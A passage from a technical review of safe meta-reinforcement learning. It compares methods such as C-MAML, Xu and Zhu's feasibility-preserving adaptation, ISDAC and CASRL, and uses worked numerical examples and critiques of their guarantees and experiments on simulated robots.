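The shortcut ignores how the inner constraint responds to the starting point. In the speed example with p = 3 and h = 2, the true derivative of x with respect to p is 0, but the shortcut sets it to 1. But because the outer loop uses only the adapted policies, any safe reinforcement learning method can run in the inner loop. Daaboul and colleagues tried CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. The latter combines trust region updates with a learned penalty for each task.

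To make up for the lost information, C-MAML adds a constraint on the meta-policy itself. The outer problem is

- maximise the average of Rᵢ(φᵢ) over tasks;
- subject to the average of Cᵢ(φᵢ) − d being at most 0, where φᵢ are the adapted weights;
- and the average of Cᵢ(θ) − d being at most 0, where θ are the starting weights.

Each constraint has its own Lagrange multiplier, λ for the adapted policies and η for the meta-policy. The constraint on θ addresses the gap in Meta-CPO's outer problem.

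C-MAML estimates the meta-policy's cost with a global safety critic, a network trained on experience from all the tasks to predict the future cost from a given state. On each task, the agent refines a copy of this critic, so it starts with some information about which situations are dangerous. Its estimate of reward, in contrast, starts from random weights. Using a single critic requires all the tasks to share one cost function and one limit. Daaboul and colleagues consider this realistic for general hazards, such as a robot damaging itself by twisting a joint too far.

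Their formula for the critic's effect on the policy is also flawed. They intend it to make costly actions less likely, but it weights each action only by the predicted cost of the state in which the agent took it. Every action available in that state therefore gets the same weight, and the effect averages out to zero. A working version has to compare actions with one another, as the advantage estimates in their inner loop do.

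### What C-MAML's averages conceal

In Daaboul and colleagues' experiments, a simulated point robot had to reach a goal without touching hazards or fragile vases. The main environment had 106 layouts, each with ten hazards and ten vases in different positions. The researchers measured adaptation on the same 106 layouts that made up the training distribution, so the results give little evidence of how well the robot would adapt to new layouts.

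The experiments compared four starting policies: C-MAML's, a random one, one pretrained with TRPO-Lagrangian, and one from unconstrained MAML. Each was then adapted with TRPO-Lagrangian for ten updates. With a cost limit of 5, C-MAML adapted faster than the random policy and kept its average cost close to the limit. The pretrained and unconstrained policies adapted faster still but had higher costs. Results were similar with CPO in the inner loop and a limit of 10. In an easier environment with a single vase and a limit of 0.75, C-MAML's average cost came down to the limit only after ten updates.

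Daaboul and colleagues also ran C-MAML with η fixed at zero, which removes the constraint on the meta-policy. Costs during meta-training became more volatile, and the adapted policies stayed within the cost limit less consistently. Both versions sometimes exceeded the limit.

The researchers also picked two layouts at random and recorded the cost after every update. On layout 122, C-MAML's cost started at 2.9, rose to 6.0 and ended at 4.3, so it was never far above the limit of 5. Layout 233 was much harder:

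| Starting policy on layout 233 | Cost before adapting | Highest cost | Cost after ten updates | Return after ten updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-MAML | 9.9 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Pretrained | 45.6 | 60.0 | 37.1 | 0.1 |
| Random | 1.8 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

C-MAML ended with the highest return and no cost, but it exceeded the cost limit at every measurement before the last. The constraint on the meta-policy did not prevent this, because it applies to the average cost over tasks. If the cost were 31.2 on one layout and 4.7 on each of the other 105, the average would be just under 5, which satisfies the constraint. The random policy was safer for most of the adaptation, mainly because it accomplished very little.

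### What later work changed

Xu and Zhu require the meta-policy to be feasible on every task, so they do not average over tasks as C-MAML does. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, each training iteration computes the gradient on the task where the current policy violates its constraint the most. A layout like 233, which has little influence on C-MAML's average, would determine the update here. Xu and Zhu also report the highest cost across the test tasks, which would reveal such a layout.

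The inner step in Xu and Zhu's method has a closed-form solution, so the outer loop does not have to differentiate through a solver. The outer loop also avoids second derivatives. They report up to 70 per cent faster training and 50 per cent faster testing than existing methods.

The need for data is harder to remove. With five tasks and five steps on each, Meta-CPO collects 25 batches of new episodes for one outer update. Li and colleagues left Meta-CPO and Xu and Zhu's method out of their 2026 experiments because they could not get satisfactory performance from either method within their interaction budget. They suggest poor sample efficiency may be the reason, but report no scores for either. Their own algorithm reuses stored experience during training and keeps its weights fixed on a new task.

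## Can every policy used during adaptation be safe?

Meta-CPO and C-MAML can both begin a new task with a policy that exceeds the cost limit, then take several updates to bring the cost down. Xu and Zhu designed their method, which they presented at NeurIPS in 2025, to prevent this. If the first policy is feasible and every update preserves feasibility, then by induction the agent never runs an infeasible policy. Meta-training provides the feasible first policy, and a new kind of adaptation step keeps the policy feasible after each update.

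### A feasible starting policy

Let π_φ be the meta-policy, with weights φ, and let π^τ be the policy that one adaptation step produces on task τ. Meta-training solves

- maximise the average of R_τ(π^τ) over tasks;
- subject to C_τ(π_φ) ≤ d_τ + δ for every task τ.

Here δ is an optional allowance, which is zero if the agent must be strictly safe. If there are several kinds of cost, each has its own limit and allowance.

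As in MAML, the objective is the reward after adaptation. The meta-policy must satisfy the constraint on every task, whereas C-MAML constrains only the average across tasks. Such a policy may not exist, so the method relies on the simultaneous Slater condition, which guarantees that one does.

### A step that preserves feasibility

On a new task, the agent runs its current policy and estimates the advantage of each action. The reward advantage A(s, a) is the extra reward the agent expects from taking action a in state s and then returning to its current policy, compared with following that policy from the start. The cost advantage A_c(s, a) is the same quantity for cost.

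The agent then picks the new policy π that

- maximises the expected value of A under π, minus λ·KL;
- subject to C(π_φ) + (expected value of A_c under π)/(1 − γ) + λ_c·KL ≤ d + δ.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π_φ, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Both expectations use the states that the current policy visits.

The first two terms of the constraint predict the new policy's cost. The prediction is imperfect because a new policy leads the agent into different states, so the third term adds a margin that grows with the size of the policy change. If λ_c is large enough, the left-hand side is never below the true cost, and any policy that satisfies the constraint is feasible.

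The agent can always find such a policy if its current one is feasible, because it can keep the current one. In that case the expected advantages and the divergence are all zero, and the constraint reduces to C(π_φ) ≤ d + δ, which already holds. The objective is also zero, so the best new policy has an objective value of at least zero. Xu and Zhu show that, with a suitable λ, this policy's actual reward is at least as high as the current policy's. The same argument then applies to the next step, which starts from the new policy.

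### The closed form

This problem has an explicit solution:

π^τ(a | s) ∝ exp( f_φ(s, a) + [A(s, a) − u·A_c(s, a)]/η ).

- f_φ(s, a) is the score that the policy network gives to action a in state s. The meta-policy's own probabilities are proportional to exp(f_φ).
- u ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on cost.
- η = λ + (1 − γ)·u·λ_c controls the size of the step. A larger η keeps the new policy closer to the old one.
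- The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that the probabilities in each state add up to 1.

In other words, the agent multiplies each action's old probability by a factor that is large if the action earns a lot of reward for its cost. With several costs, u·A_c becomes a sum with one multiplier per cost.

Xu and Zhu find u by the dual method, which searches over multipliers instead of policies. For each trial value of u, the formula gives a policy, and the agent checks that policy's predicted cost, then raises or lowers u as in a Lagrangian method. This search is a convex problem with one unknown per constraint, regardless of the network's size, whereas Cho and Sun's solver has to find every weight of the new policy at once.

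Meta-training also needs no Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, because the closed-form formula for π^τ contains no gradient. The outer loop needs only the first derivatives of the scores, the advantages and u with respect to φ. MAML, by contrast, needs second derivatives because its inner update contains a gradient.

### An example with three actions

Suppose an agent makes one decision per episode, choosing between a cautious, a moderate and a risky action. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, their costs are 0, 0.2 and 1, and the cost limit is 0.2. The meta-policy takes the three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its expected reward is 0.50 and its expected cost is 0.16.

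We set η = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The agent makes only one decision, so its choices cannot lead it into unfamiliar states, and the cost prediction needs no extra margin. Rewards and costs can also replace their advantages, because each differs from its advantage by a constant that is the same for every action and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled.

With u = 0, the agent multiplies the three probabilities by 1, e and e². This gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which rescale to 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The expected cost is then 0.42, more than twice the limit. With u = 1.6, the factors are 1, e^0.68 and e^0.4, so the risky action's probability rises much less.

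| u | Cautious, moderate, risky | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.42 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.39, 0.43, 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| 1.6 | 0.45, 0.44, 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.48, 0.44, 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.60 |

The search therefore settles near u = 1.6, where the agent uses the whole cost allowance and its expected reward has risen from 0.50 to about 0.66.

The best feasible policy always takes the moderate action, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.2. One step achieves only part of that reward, but further steps of the same kind raise it to 0.75, then 0.83, and to 0.94 after five steps in total. The cost stays at 0.20 as the agent gradually replaces both the cautious and the risky action with the moderate one.

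### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem says how well the policy does after one step from the best meta-policy. It depends on how widely the tasks are spread, which enters as a quantity S in the cost bound and a variance V in the reward bound. Let

B = 4γα·A_c,max·S/(1 − γ)²,

where A_c,max is the largest cost advantage and α is a constant from the proof. The designer picks a number ε between 0 and B and sets the allowance to δ = B − ε. Then:

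- on every task, the adapted policy's cost is at most d + B − ε;
- its average reward falls short of a benchmark by at most 4γα·A_max·V/(1 − γ)², where A_max is the largest reward advantage.

The benchmark is the ε-conservative optimum, which is the best policy on each task whose cost is at most d − ε.

Setting ε = B makes the allowance zero, so the policy is strictly feasible on every task, but the theorem then compares its reward only with that of a more cautious policy. Setting ε = 0 makes the benchmark the true optimum, but the cost may exceed the limit by up to B. The meta-policy may also exceed the limit, so anytime safety is no longer guaranteed. The conflict disappears only when the tasks are so similar that B is close to zero.

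In the three-action example, the best feasible policy earns a reward of 1, but a cautious benchmark can earn much less. With ε = 0.1, the benchmark policy's cost can be at most 0.1, so it takes the moderate action half the time and earns 0.5. With ε = 0.2, it must always take the cautious action and earns 0. Costs in this example cannot be negative, so with any larger ε no policy qualifies and the reward guarantee is vacuous.

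This may well happen in practice, since the constants are large. For γ = 0.99, 4γ/(1 − γ)² is 39,600, so B is small only if the product of α, the cost advantages and the spread of tasks is tiny. The required margins are also large. The theorem sets λ_c to 2γα·A_c,max/(1 − γ)², which is 19,800 if α and A_c,max are both 1. An agent with one unit of cost to spare could then make a cost-neutral change with a divergence of at most 0.00005. The first step in the three-action example has a divergence of about 0.05, a thousand times as much. As with CPO, the theory mainly shows that the update has the right form, and experiments are needed to show whether it works with steps of a useful size.

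### Xu and Zhu's experiments

Xu and Zhu tested their method in six simulated environments. In Half-Cheetah, Humanoid and Hopper, legged robots learn to move. In Car-Circle, Point-Button and Point-Circle, a vehicle or a simple robot has to avoid collisions. They compared their method with Meta-CPO, MAML with a fixed penalty, and Meta-CRPO. Meta-CRPO appears to be a meta-learning version of CRPO, the algorithm that Khattar and colleagues run within each task.

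Xu and Zhu recorded the average reward over the test tasks and the highest cost on any of them at every adaptation step up to the fifteenth. They report strict compliance with the constraints and better rewards than existing methods. In Half-Cheetah, the methods differed little in safety in absolute terms, since their highest costs at meta-test all lay between roughly 9.5 and 12.5. In Point-Circle, the highest costs ranged from about 5 to 25.

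If the saving of up to 70 per cent in training refers to time per iteration, meta-training can run more than three times as fast. However, the training comparison measures computation per iteration, not the number of episodes the agent needs. No matter how quickly the formula can be computed, the agent must first gather the data needed to estimate the advantages it uses.

### Retests by other groups

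Ni and Kamgarpour compared their own algorithm with Xu and Zhu's and with two safe reinforcement learning methods that have no training phase, DOPE+ and LB-SGD. They used ten test tasks on the 7 × 7 grid, where only the noise level differs between tasks. Entering an unsafe cell costs 10, and the limit on the expected discounted cost is 1.5. All four methods stayed safe throughout. The new algorithm had about half the regret of the best baseline, where regret is the total reward lost, over all iterations, by not yet having the optimal policy.

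This experiment tested only the adaptation step. For fairness, Ni and Kamgarpour started every method from the same policy, computed for the noisiest possible task. Typical test tasks were considerably less noisy, so the starting policy probably satisfied the constraints with a margin. Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm also had an advantage on reward, because it only has to find a suitable policy among near-optimal ones stored from training, whereas Xu and Zhu's agent has to build its policy through a series of small changes.

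Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They used the original code under the name SafeMeta, tuned its settings and trained it for up to 15,000 iterations with 20 tasks in each. In two of their five environments, a simulated cheetah or ant has to run at target speeds that it has not seen in training but that come from the same range. In the other three, one a grid and two with simulated robots, the agent has to find an unseen goal among unseen obstacles, which lie mostly near the centre in training but near the edges in testing.

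In the speed tasks, SafeMeta earned higher returns but did not reduce violations as it adapted. Moeini and colleagues also varied the cost limit, for instance from 0 to 5 in the speed tasks, and found that SafeMeta's behavior did not change. They conclude that updating weights is not enough and that an agent needs a memory of earlier episodes to control its costs. This is plausible for the hidden obstacles, since the agent has to remember where it incurred costs, but less convincing for the speed tasks, where a few updates could in principle teach it a single target speed.

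Li and colleagues could not get satisfactory performance from the method, even though their tasks allow a safe start. A simulated cheetah has to run forwards or backwards, or at a given speed, and the only constraint is a speed limit shared by every task in the family. A cheetah that stands still always satisfies this limit, so the lack of a shared safe policy cannot explain the failure. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' suggestion that the cause is poor sample efficiency.

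### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is error in the estimated advantages. Ni and Kamgarpour point out that the guarantee assumes the test task is known. An agent that knows the task's dynamics, rewards and costs can compute the advantages exactly, and the induction works. On a new task, the agent has to estimate the advantages from a limited number of episodes. The term λ_c·KL doesn't protect against estimation error, because it accounts for changes in which states the agent visits, not for errors in the data.

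In the three-action example, suppose the risky action has a cost of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. In 40 trial episodes, the agent takes this action about four times. If it takes it exactly four times, there is a 31 per cent chance that it incurs the cost at most once and so estimates the average cost at 0.5 or less.

With an estimate of 0.5, the agent sets u to about 1.2 and takes the risky action 24 per cent of the time. It calculates an expected cost of 0.20, but the true cost is 0.32. If it overestimates the cost by the same amount, at 1.5, the true cost is 0.16. The two errors do not cancel, because the average true cost is 0.24, which is still above the limit. The formula gives more probability to actions with lower estimated costs, so it favours actions whose costs the agent has underestimated. Once one policy is infeasible, the induction no longer guarantees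 that the next one is feasible.

More data would help keep the policies safe. For a single task, *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a related algorithm that updates its policy by solving a small convex problem at each step. It gives an explicit bound on the number of episodes that make the estimates accurate enough for each update to a safe policy to produce another safe policy with high probability. The agent collects those episodes with its current policy, which is safe, so they need not break the constraint, but they slow adaptation down.

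The retests fit this explanation fairly well. A 7 × 7 grid with four actions has at most 196 state-action pairs, few enough for the agent to estimate each one separately, and a starting policy whose cost is well below the limit can tolerate some error. The cheetah and the ant have continuous states and actions, so neural networks have to estimate the advantages. Moeini and colleagues used batches of 1,500 for these two tasks, which is about twenty full-length episodes if they counted time steps. With continuous actions, the closed-form solution can also be a distribution that an ordinary policy network cannot represent, in which case the agent has to approximate it.

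Errors of this kind could also explain why SafeMeta did not respond to the cost limit. In the formula, a lower limit should raise u and make the policy more cautious. If the agent underestimates its costs so badly that every limit looks easy to meet, u stays at zero and the limit has no effect. A cap on the size of the updates could produce the same result. Moeini and colleagues list a maximum divergence of 0.001 among their settings, about a fiftieth of the first step in the three-action example. If this cap applied during adaptation, the policy may hardly have changed.

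Some of the violations may fall outside the guarantee, which covers only tasks where the meta-policy already meets the cost limits. Moeini and colleagues moved the obstacles to places where they rarely appeared in training. They also tested with limits close to zero, which a meta-policy trained for looser limits may exceed. But the speed tasks resembled those in training, so the new obstacle positions cannot explain the violations on those tasks.

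A related problem is that learning is slow, because the agent has to run new episodes after every update to re-estimate the advantages. Li and colleagues criticise optimisation-based methods for this dependence on fresh data. An earlier method by Xu and Zhu (2024), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Universal Policy Adaptation*, used less data by taking several optimisation steps on a single batch, but it had no cost constraint. Reusing a batch is riskier under a constraint, because an error in the cost estimates affects every step instead of one.

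None of the retests varied the accuracy of the advantages while keeping everything else fixed. A simulator would allow this test because it can restart from any state and compute nearly exact advantages, which could then be compared with estimates from 10, 100 or 1,000 episodes. If SafeMeta kept to the limit with the nearly exact advantages but not with estimates from 10 episodes, the problem would be the data. If it failed in both cases, the cause would have to be the starting policy, the step size or the code.

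## How can an agent act safely before it knows its task?

Xu and Zhu's agent stores what it learns about a new task in its policy weights and must re-estimate costs after every update. An agent can instead keep its weights fixed and maintain a belief about the task, as PEARL and VariBAD do. Its actions depend on both its physical state and its belief, so it can act cautiously until it has evidence about the task.

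### The belief as part of the state

Suppose the walking robot is halfway along a corridor and could start to run. Running is safe if the robot knows the floor is rubber, but risky if the floor might be wet tile. A safety rule based only on position and speed can't distinguish between these two situations.

Li and colleagues call the pair (s, b) the information state, where s is the physical state and b is the belief. The belief gives each task i a probability b(i), which changes after every step according to Bayes' rule:

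b′(i) = Pᵢ(o | s, a)·b(i) / Σⱼ Pⱼ(o | s, a)·b(j).

Here o is what the agent observes after taking action a in state s. It consists of the reward, the next state and a reading of how close that next state is to violating the constraint. Pᵢ(o | s, a) is the probability of this observation in task i. Suppose the robot considers rubber and wet tile equally likely, and its foot slips slightly on 10 per cent of steps on rubber and 40 per cent on tile. After one slip, the probability it assigns to rubber falls from 0.5 to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20) = 0.2.

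Including the belief in the state turns an unknown task into a known decision problem with more states, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the equation for its optimal value:

V(s, b) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a)·V(s′, b′) ].

The sum runs over next states s′, and P(s′ | s, b, a) is the belief-weighted average of the tasks' transition probabilities. Because the updated belief b′ appears on the right-hand side, an action's value includes the benefit of what the agent learns from it. The optimal policy therefore explores as much as is worthwhile, without a separate exploration bonus.

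Exact solutions are infeasible for most problems because there are too many information states. A 7 × 7 grid has only 49 cells, but with ten possible tasks and beliefs rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 92,378 possible beliefs and about 4.5 million information states. Practical methods therefore approximate the belief, the value or both.

### Early work: limits on expected cost

Researchers added safety to this framework well before the term "safe meta-reinforcement learning" existed. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) restricts exploration to policies that reach a chosen safety level under the agent's belief. To make this computable, it replaces the belief with one average model and corrects the rewards so that the estimated value never exceeds the true expected value. Errors from the approximation can therefore only make the agent too cautious.

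Also in 2012, *Cost-Sensitive Exploration in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, by Kim, Kim and Poupart, limited the expected total cost. The agent tracks its state, belief and remaining budget. After a step with cost c, the budget changes from d to (d − c)/γ, where dividing by γ accounts for discounting.

In one test by Kim and colleagues, a robot collected flags in a maze, and every action except resting at the charging station drained its battery. With a loose cost limit, the robot went from flag to flag. With a tighter one, it returned to the station between flags. It also often went there before reaching the first flag, while it was still unsure how often its moves would fail. The average cost met the limit or exceeded it by a statistically insignificant amount. But the maze had just 264 states, and the researchers left only one number unknown, the probability that a move fails, to keep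 the computation manageable.

Lee, Jang and colleagues, in *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming*, replaced the infinite set of beliefs with a finite sample. When an update leads to a belief outside the sample, their model moves to a nearby belief within it. They proved that this changes the best achievable reward by at most

γ(τ(1 − γ) + C_max)·R_max·ε / (τ(1 − γ)³),

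where ε is the largest distance from an updated belief to the sample, R_max and C_max are the largest reward and cost per step, and τ is the amount by which some policy stays below the cost limit. If γ = 0.95 and the other constants are 1, the bound is 7,980 times ε. The total reward can be at most 20, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0025. Covering the beliefs that densely takes a very large sample unless there are few unknowns.

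Another weakness of a limit on expected cost is that the expectation is also over tasks, so an agent can meet the limit despite a high cost on an unlikely task, as with the left–right tasks A and B. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) gives a stronger guarantee over time by bounding total violation by an amount that does not grow with the number of episodes. But this bound is also an average over the prior, the agent's belief before it has any data, so total violation on some tasks can be much larger.

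### The probability of never violating

Li and colleagues replace the expected cost with the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state. Let Q(s, b, a) be this probability if the agent takes action a now and then acts as safely as possible. They call it the safety value, and it satisfies

Q(s, b, a) = g(s)·Σ P(o | s, b, a)·V(s′, b′), with V(s, b) = max over a of Q(s, b, a).

The factor g(s) is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 if not, so a single violation makes the whole product zero. The sum runs over possible observations, each leading to a new state s′ and a new belief b′.

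Suppose the robot comes to a dark patch on the floor that is equally likely to be a rubber mat or spilled oil. Rushing across is safe on rubber, but the robot is certain to fall on oil. The safety value of rushing is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

The robot can also press one foot against the edge of the patch, which is harmless and reveals whether the patch is rubber or oil. It can then rush across if the patch is rubber or turn back if it is oil. Both actions are safe, so the probe has a safety value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Once the robot has felt rubber, rushing also has a safety value of 1, even though the robot is in the same place as before.

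Turning back without probing also has a safety value of 1. The robot probes to earn more reward, since it can take the shorter route whenever the patch is rubber. Probing becomes necessary for safety when no option is safe in both tasks. In tasks A and B without the waiting action, the best safety value is 0.5, but it rises to 1 if the agent can read a sign before choosing a direction.

*Deception Game* (2023), an earlier method, also computes safety from both the physical state and the robot's belief, for a robot moving near another agent. The belief determines which actions the robot expects from the other agent, and the robot's safety is judged against the worst of these. Li and colleagues instead average over tasks, so their robot may take a small risk of disaster that a worst-case analysis would rule out.

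### Why the safety value needs a discount

To learn a value function, an algorithm usually starts from a guess and applies the recursive equation repeatedly until the values settle. This works reliably if each application shrinks the error by at least a fixed factor. Such an update is called a contraction, and the equation then has only one solution.

The safety equation is generally not a contraction. For example, if a robot stands still in a state that is safe forever, the equation reduces to V = V, which holds for any value of V. If the initial guess is 0, every update returns 0, although the true value is 1.

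Li and colleagues therefore introduce a safety discount γ_h between 0 and 1:

Q(s, b, a) = (1 − γ_h)·g(s) + γ_h·g(s)·Σ P(o | s, b, a)·V(s′, b′).

For the stationary robot this becomes V = (1 − γ_h) + γ_h·V, whose only solution is V = 1. With γ_h = 0.99, an initial guess of 0 rises to 0.63 after 100 updates and 0.99 after 500. Li and colleagues prove that the discounted update is always a contraction.

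The discounted value is still a probability. If the episode ended after each step with probability 1 − γ_h, whatever the robot does, the value would be the probability that the episode ends before any violation. As γ_h approaches 1, the value of any fixed policy approaches the original probability of never violating.

The discount also makes the value more useful for comparing risks. A robot that falls on one step in 10,000 and a robot that falls on one step in 1,000 will both eventually fall, so both have an undiscounted value of 0. With γ_h = 0.99, their values are 0.99 and 0.91.

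On the other hand, discounting gives distant dangers less weight. An action that guarantees a fall 300 steps later has a true safety value of 0 but a discounted value of 0.951. A filter that accepts anything above 0.95 would allow it, and by the time the value dropped below the threshold, nothing could prevent the fall. The discount factor has to be close enough to 1 to account for the longest delay between a mistake and its consequences.

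### ISDAC

Li and colleagues' practical algorithm is called Information Safety Dual Actor-Critic (ISDAC). It uses neural networks in place of the exact belief and the exact values:

- The encoder reads the context and outputs a normal distribution over a short vector ξ, which represents the task, as in PEARL.
- The safety critic estimates the discounted safety value of an action, given the state and ξ. The algorithm trains two copies and uses the lower estimate.
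- The safety actor outputs the action with the highest estimated safety value.
- The task actor and its own critic pursue reward.

At each step, the agent samples ξ from the encoder's distribution, and the task actor proposes an action. If the safety critic's estimate for this action is below 1 − δ, the agent takes the safety actor's action instead. The agent uses this filter during both meta-training and meta-test. The safety actor's action does not have to meet the threshold, because the agent must act even when every option is risky.

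The task actor also learns to propose safer actions. It maximizes the estimated reward plus λ times the safety value, with a bonus for varied actions. The weight λ is a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the average safety value of the proposed actions is at least 1 − δ. Without the safety term, the task actor could keep proposing actions that the filter rejects.

The theorems about the safety value assume an exact belief over a finite set of tasks. They do not cover the encoder, and ISDAC has no guarantee on the number of violations. Besides ordinary network errors, the algorithm departs from the theory in two ways.

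The critic receives a single sample of ξ instead of the whole belief. If the encoder gives rubber and oil roughly equal probability, about half the samples may look like rubber, and for those the critic may rate rushing as safe. The agent draws a new sample at every step, so if it waits in front of the patch for five steps, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one sample looks like rubber.

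The other difference is in learning from observations. The exact equation updates the belief along with the state, whereas ISDAC's training target for the safety critic uses the same ξ before and after the action. In tasks A and B with a sign, the exact value of reading the sign is 1, because the agent will then know which way to go. If ξ doesn't identify the task, ISDAC's target still treats the task as unknown after the agent reads the sign, so the target value of reading it is only 0.5. The algorithm may therefore undervalue probes that are worth taking in theory.

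### What a 95 per cent threshold allows

Li and colleagues describe δ as a small constant for numerical stability, but in the filter it also sets how much risk the agent accepts. Suppose the foot test is imperfect, and a patch feels firm 97 per cent of the time on rubber and 3 per cent of the time on oil. If the robot starts with equal odds on each, a firm reading raises its belief in rubber to 0.97. Rushing then has a safety value of 0.97 and passes the filter with δ = 0.05, so the robot will fall on 3 per cent of the patches that feel firm.

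This figure depends on the prior. If nine out of ten patches in the real building are oil, the correct belief after a firm reading is 0.1 × 0.97/(0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.03), or 0.78. The robot still calculates 0.97 and rushes. Because its belief is wrong, it falls on 22 per cent of the patches that feel firm, even though the filter works as intended.

Leaving a task out of the prior is worse than giving it the wrong probability. Bayes' rule multiplies a task's prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence under that task, so a task that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. If training included rubber and oil but not ice, and ice feels firm like rubber, then on ice the robot will become confident that it is standing on rubber.

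Even with a correct prior, small risks can add up. The safety value assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after the current action, but the task actor takes over again at the next step. If a corridor has 20 patches, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of being oil after a firm reading, every crossing passes the filter, but the agent has only a 54 per cent chance of getting through the corridor without a fall.

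The filter also does not account for how bad a violation is. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) does this with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. Its controller measures how far each predicted trajectory stays from a violation, with negative numbers for violations. At a 95 per cent level, this measure must average at least zero over the worst 5 per cent of trajectories, which is stricter than requiring at least 95 per cent of trajectories to be safe.

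Suppose rushing over a firm patch leaves a margin of 1 on rubber and −10 on oil. The worst 5 per cent of outcomes are the 3 per cent on oil and 2 per cent on rubber, so their average is (0.03 × −10 + 0.02 × 1)/0.05 = −5.6. Rushing therefore violates the CVaR constraint, even though it is safe with probability 0.97.

Enwerem and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated robot arm that had to insert an object into a partly filled slot whose position it knew only roughly. With high risk aversion, the controller succeeded in 82 per cent of trials and caused no contact violations. A risk-neutral version succeeded in 55 per cent and a chance-constrained controller in 50 per cent, and both caused contact violations. The chance-constrained controller also used a single estimate of the position instead of a belief, so comparing it with the risk-averse controller does not isolate the effect of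 CVaR.

The safety guarantee holds for the exact optimisation problem. The controller in the experiments uses a finite number of samples and replaces the hard constraint with a penalty, and Enwerem and colleagues state that it does not guarantee safety. Their extension to repeated decisions adds up the risk of each decision, so at 5 per cent per decision the bound on total risk reaches 100 per cent after 20 decisions and no longer guarantees anything.

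### The HalfCheetah experiments

Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, in two environments with a speed limit. In one, the robot earns reward for running fast either forwards or backwards, depending on the task, and its speed must not exceed 6.0. Running forwards and running backwards are the only two tasks, so this environment does not test adaptation to new ones.

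In the other, the robot has to match a target speed between 0 and 3 while staying below 1.5. There are 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks, each with its own target. When the target is below 1.5, the robot can match it without breaking the limit. When the target is 3, staying within the limit means a tracking error of at least 1.5 at every step.

The comparison included PEARL, which ignores safety, and PEARL-Lagrangian, which adds a learned penalty on expected cost. All three methods used the same settings and three random seeds each. The comparison left out the gradient-based safe methods.

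PEARL earned high returns but often violated the speed limit. Li and colleagues count violations as time steps spent above the limit. PEARL-Lagrangian reduced the violations, but not to near zero. ISDAC kept them near zero in both environments and still earned competitive returns. It did about as well as PEARL on tasks with low target speeds, but earned less reward on tasks with high targets because it stayed within the limit.

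These results are stronger evidence that the filter improves safety than that the belief does. The robot's body and the speed limit are the same in every task, and only the reward changes. Running at a given speed is equally safe whatever the robot believes about its task, so a safety critic that ignored the context could in principle do as well. Testing whether the belief improves safety would require tasks that differ in friction or in the location of hazards, and a baseline with the same filter but no belief. The episode totals also do not show whether the few remaining violations happened in the first steps, when the agent knew least about its task.

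### CASRL: inferring the dynamics and planning ahead

The idea of inferring the task from context and then acting cautiously is older than ISDAC. *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced CASRL, a method for environments whose hidden conditions change from one episode to the next. The agent knows which states are unsafe but not how its actions will affect the state.

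CASRL predicts the next state by adding the outputs of two models. The prior model comes from a simulator with no disturbances and ignores the context. The disturbance model predicts a correction to the prior model's output. This second model is an attentive neural process, a network that turns a set of past observations into a distribution over functions, so it also estimates how uncertain the correction is. Adapting to a new episode requires only a pass through this network, with no gradient steps.

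At each time step, CASRL samples many action sequences, simulates several possible futures for each, and executes the first action of the best sequence. It penalizes a sequence for every step at which the predicted probability of an unsafe state exceeds a threshold, and the penalty is too large for any reward to outweigh. CASRL checks the threshold once with the full prediction and once with the prior model alone, because the disturbance model may be badly wrong early in training. The final score uses CVaR to favour sequences whose worst outcomes are acceptable.

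Chen and colleagues set the threshold to zero, so one unsafe simulated future triggers the penalty. This still does not guarantee safety. If a sequence has a 3 per cent chance of ending badly, all 50 simulated futures will end safely 22 per cent of the time, even when the model is perfect.

They tested CASRL on two simulated problems with ten random seeds each. In the cart-pole problem, a cart has to swing a pole upright while keeping its angle within a permitted range. During pretraining, the pole was 0.6 metres long and the pole and cart each weighed 0.6 kilograms. Afterwards, all three values varied between 0.2 and 1.0. In the other problem, a robot arm has to bring medicine to a patient's mouth without touching the patient, whose head moves and turns at different speeds in each episode.

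CASRL earned more reward and violated the constraints less often than a version of MAML that adapts a dynamics model by gradient steps. The difference was largest for the feeding robot. Removing the check with the prior model raised the violation rate considerably but had little effect on reward. Chen and colleagues also included the rare unsafe transitions in every training batch when they were available, which made predictions more accurate in unsafe regions without reducing accuracy elsewhere.

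On the cart-pole problem, the remaining violations were concentrated at the extremes of length and mass, where the dynamics differ most from those in the middle of the range. For the feeding robot, most occurred when the patient's head moved forward quickly. The prior model was little help in these cases because it came from simulations in which the patient kept still.

CASRL assumes that conditions stay the same within an episode. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes CASRL for identifying the current conditions without predicting how they will change. The newer method forecasts the context and uses the forecast to derive safety constraints for future steps.

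### Guan and colleagues: inferring the task from costs

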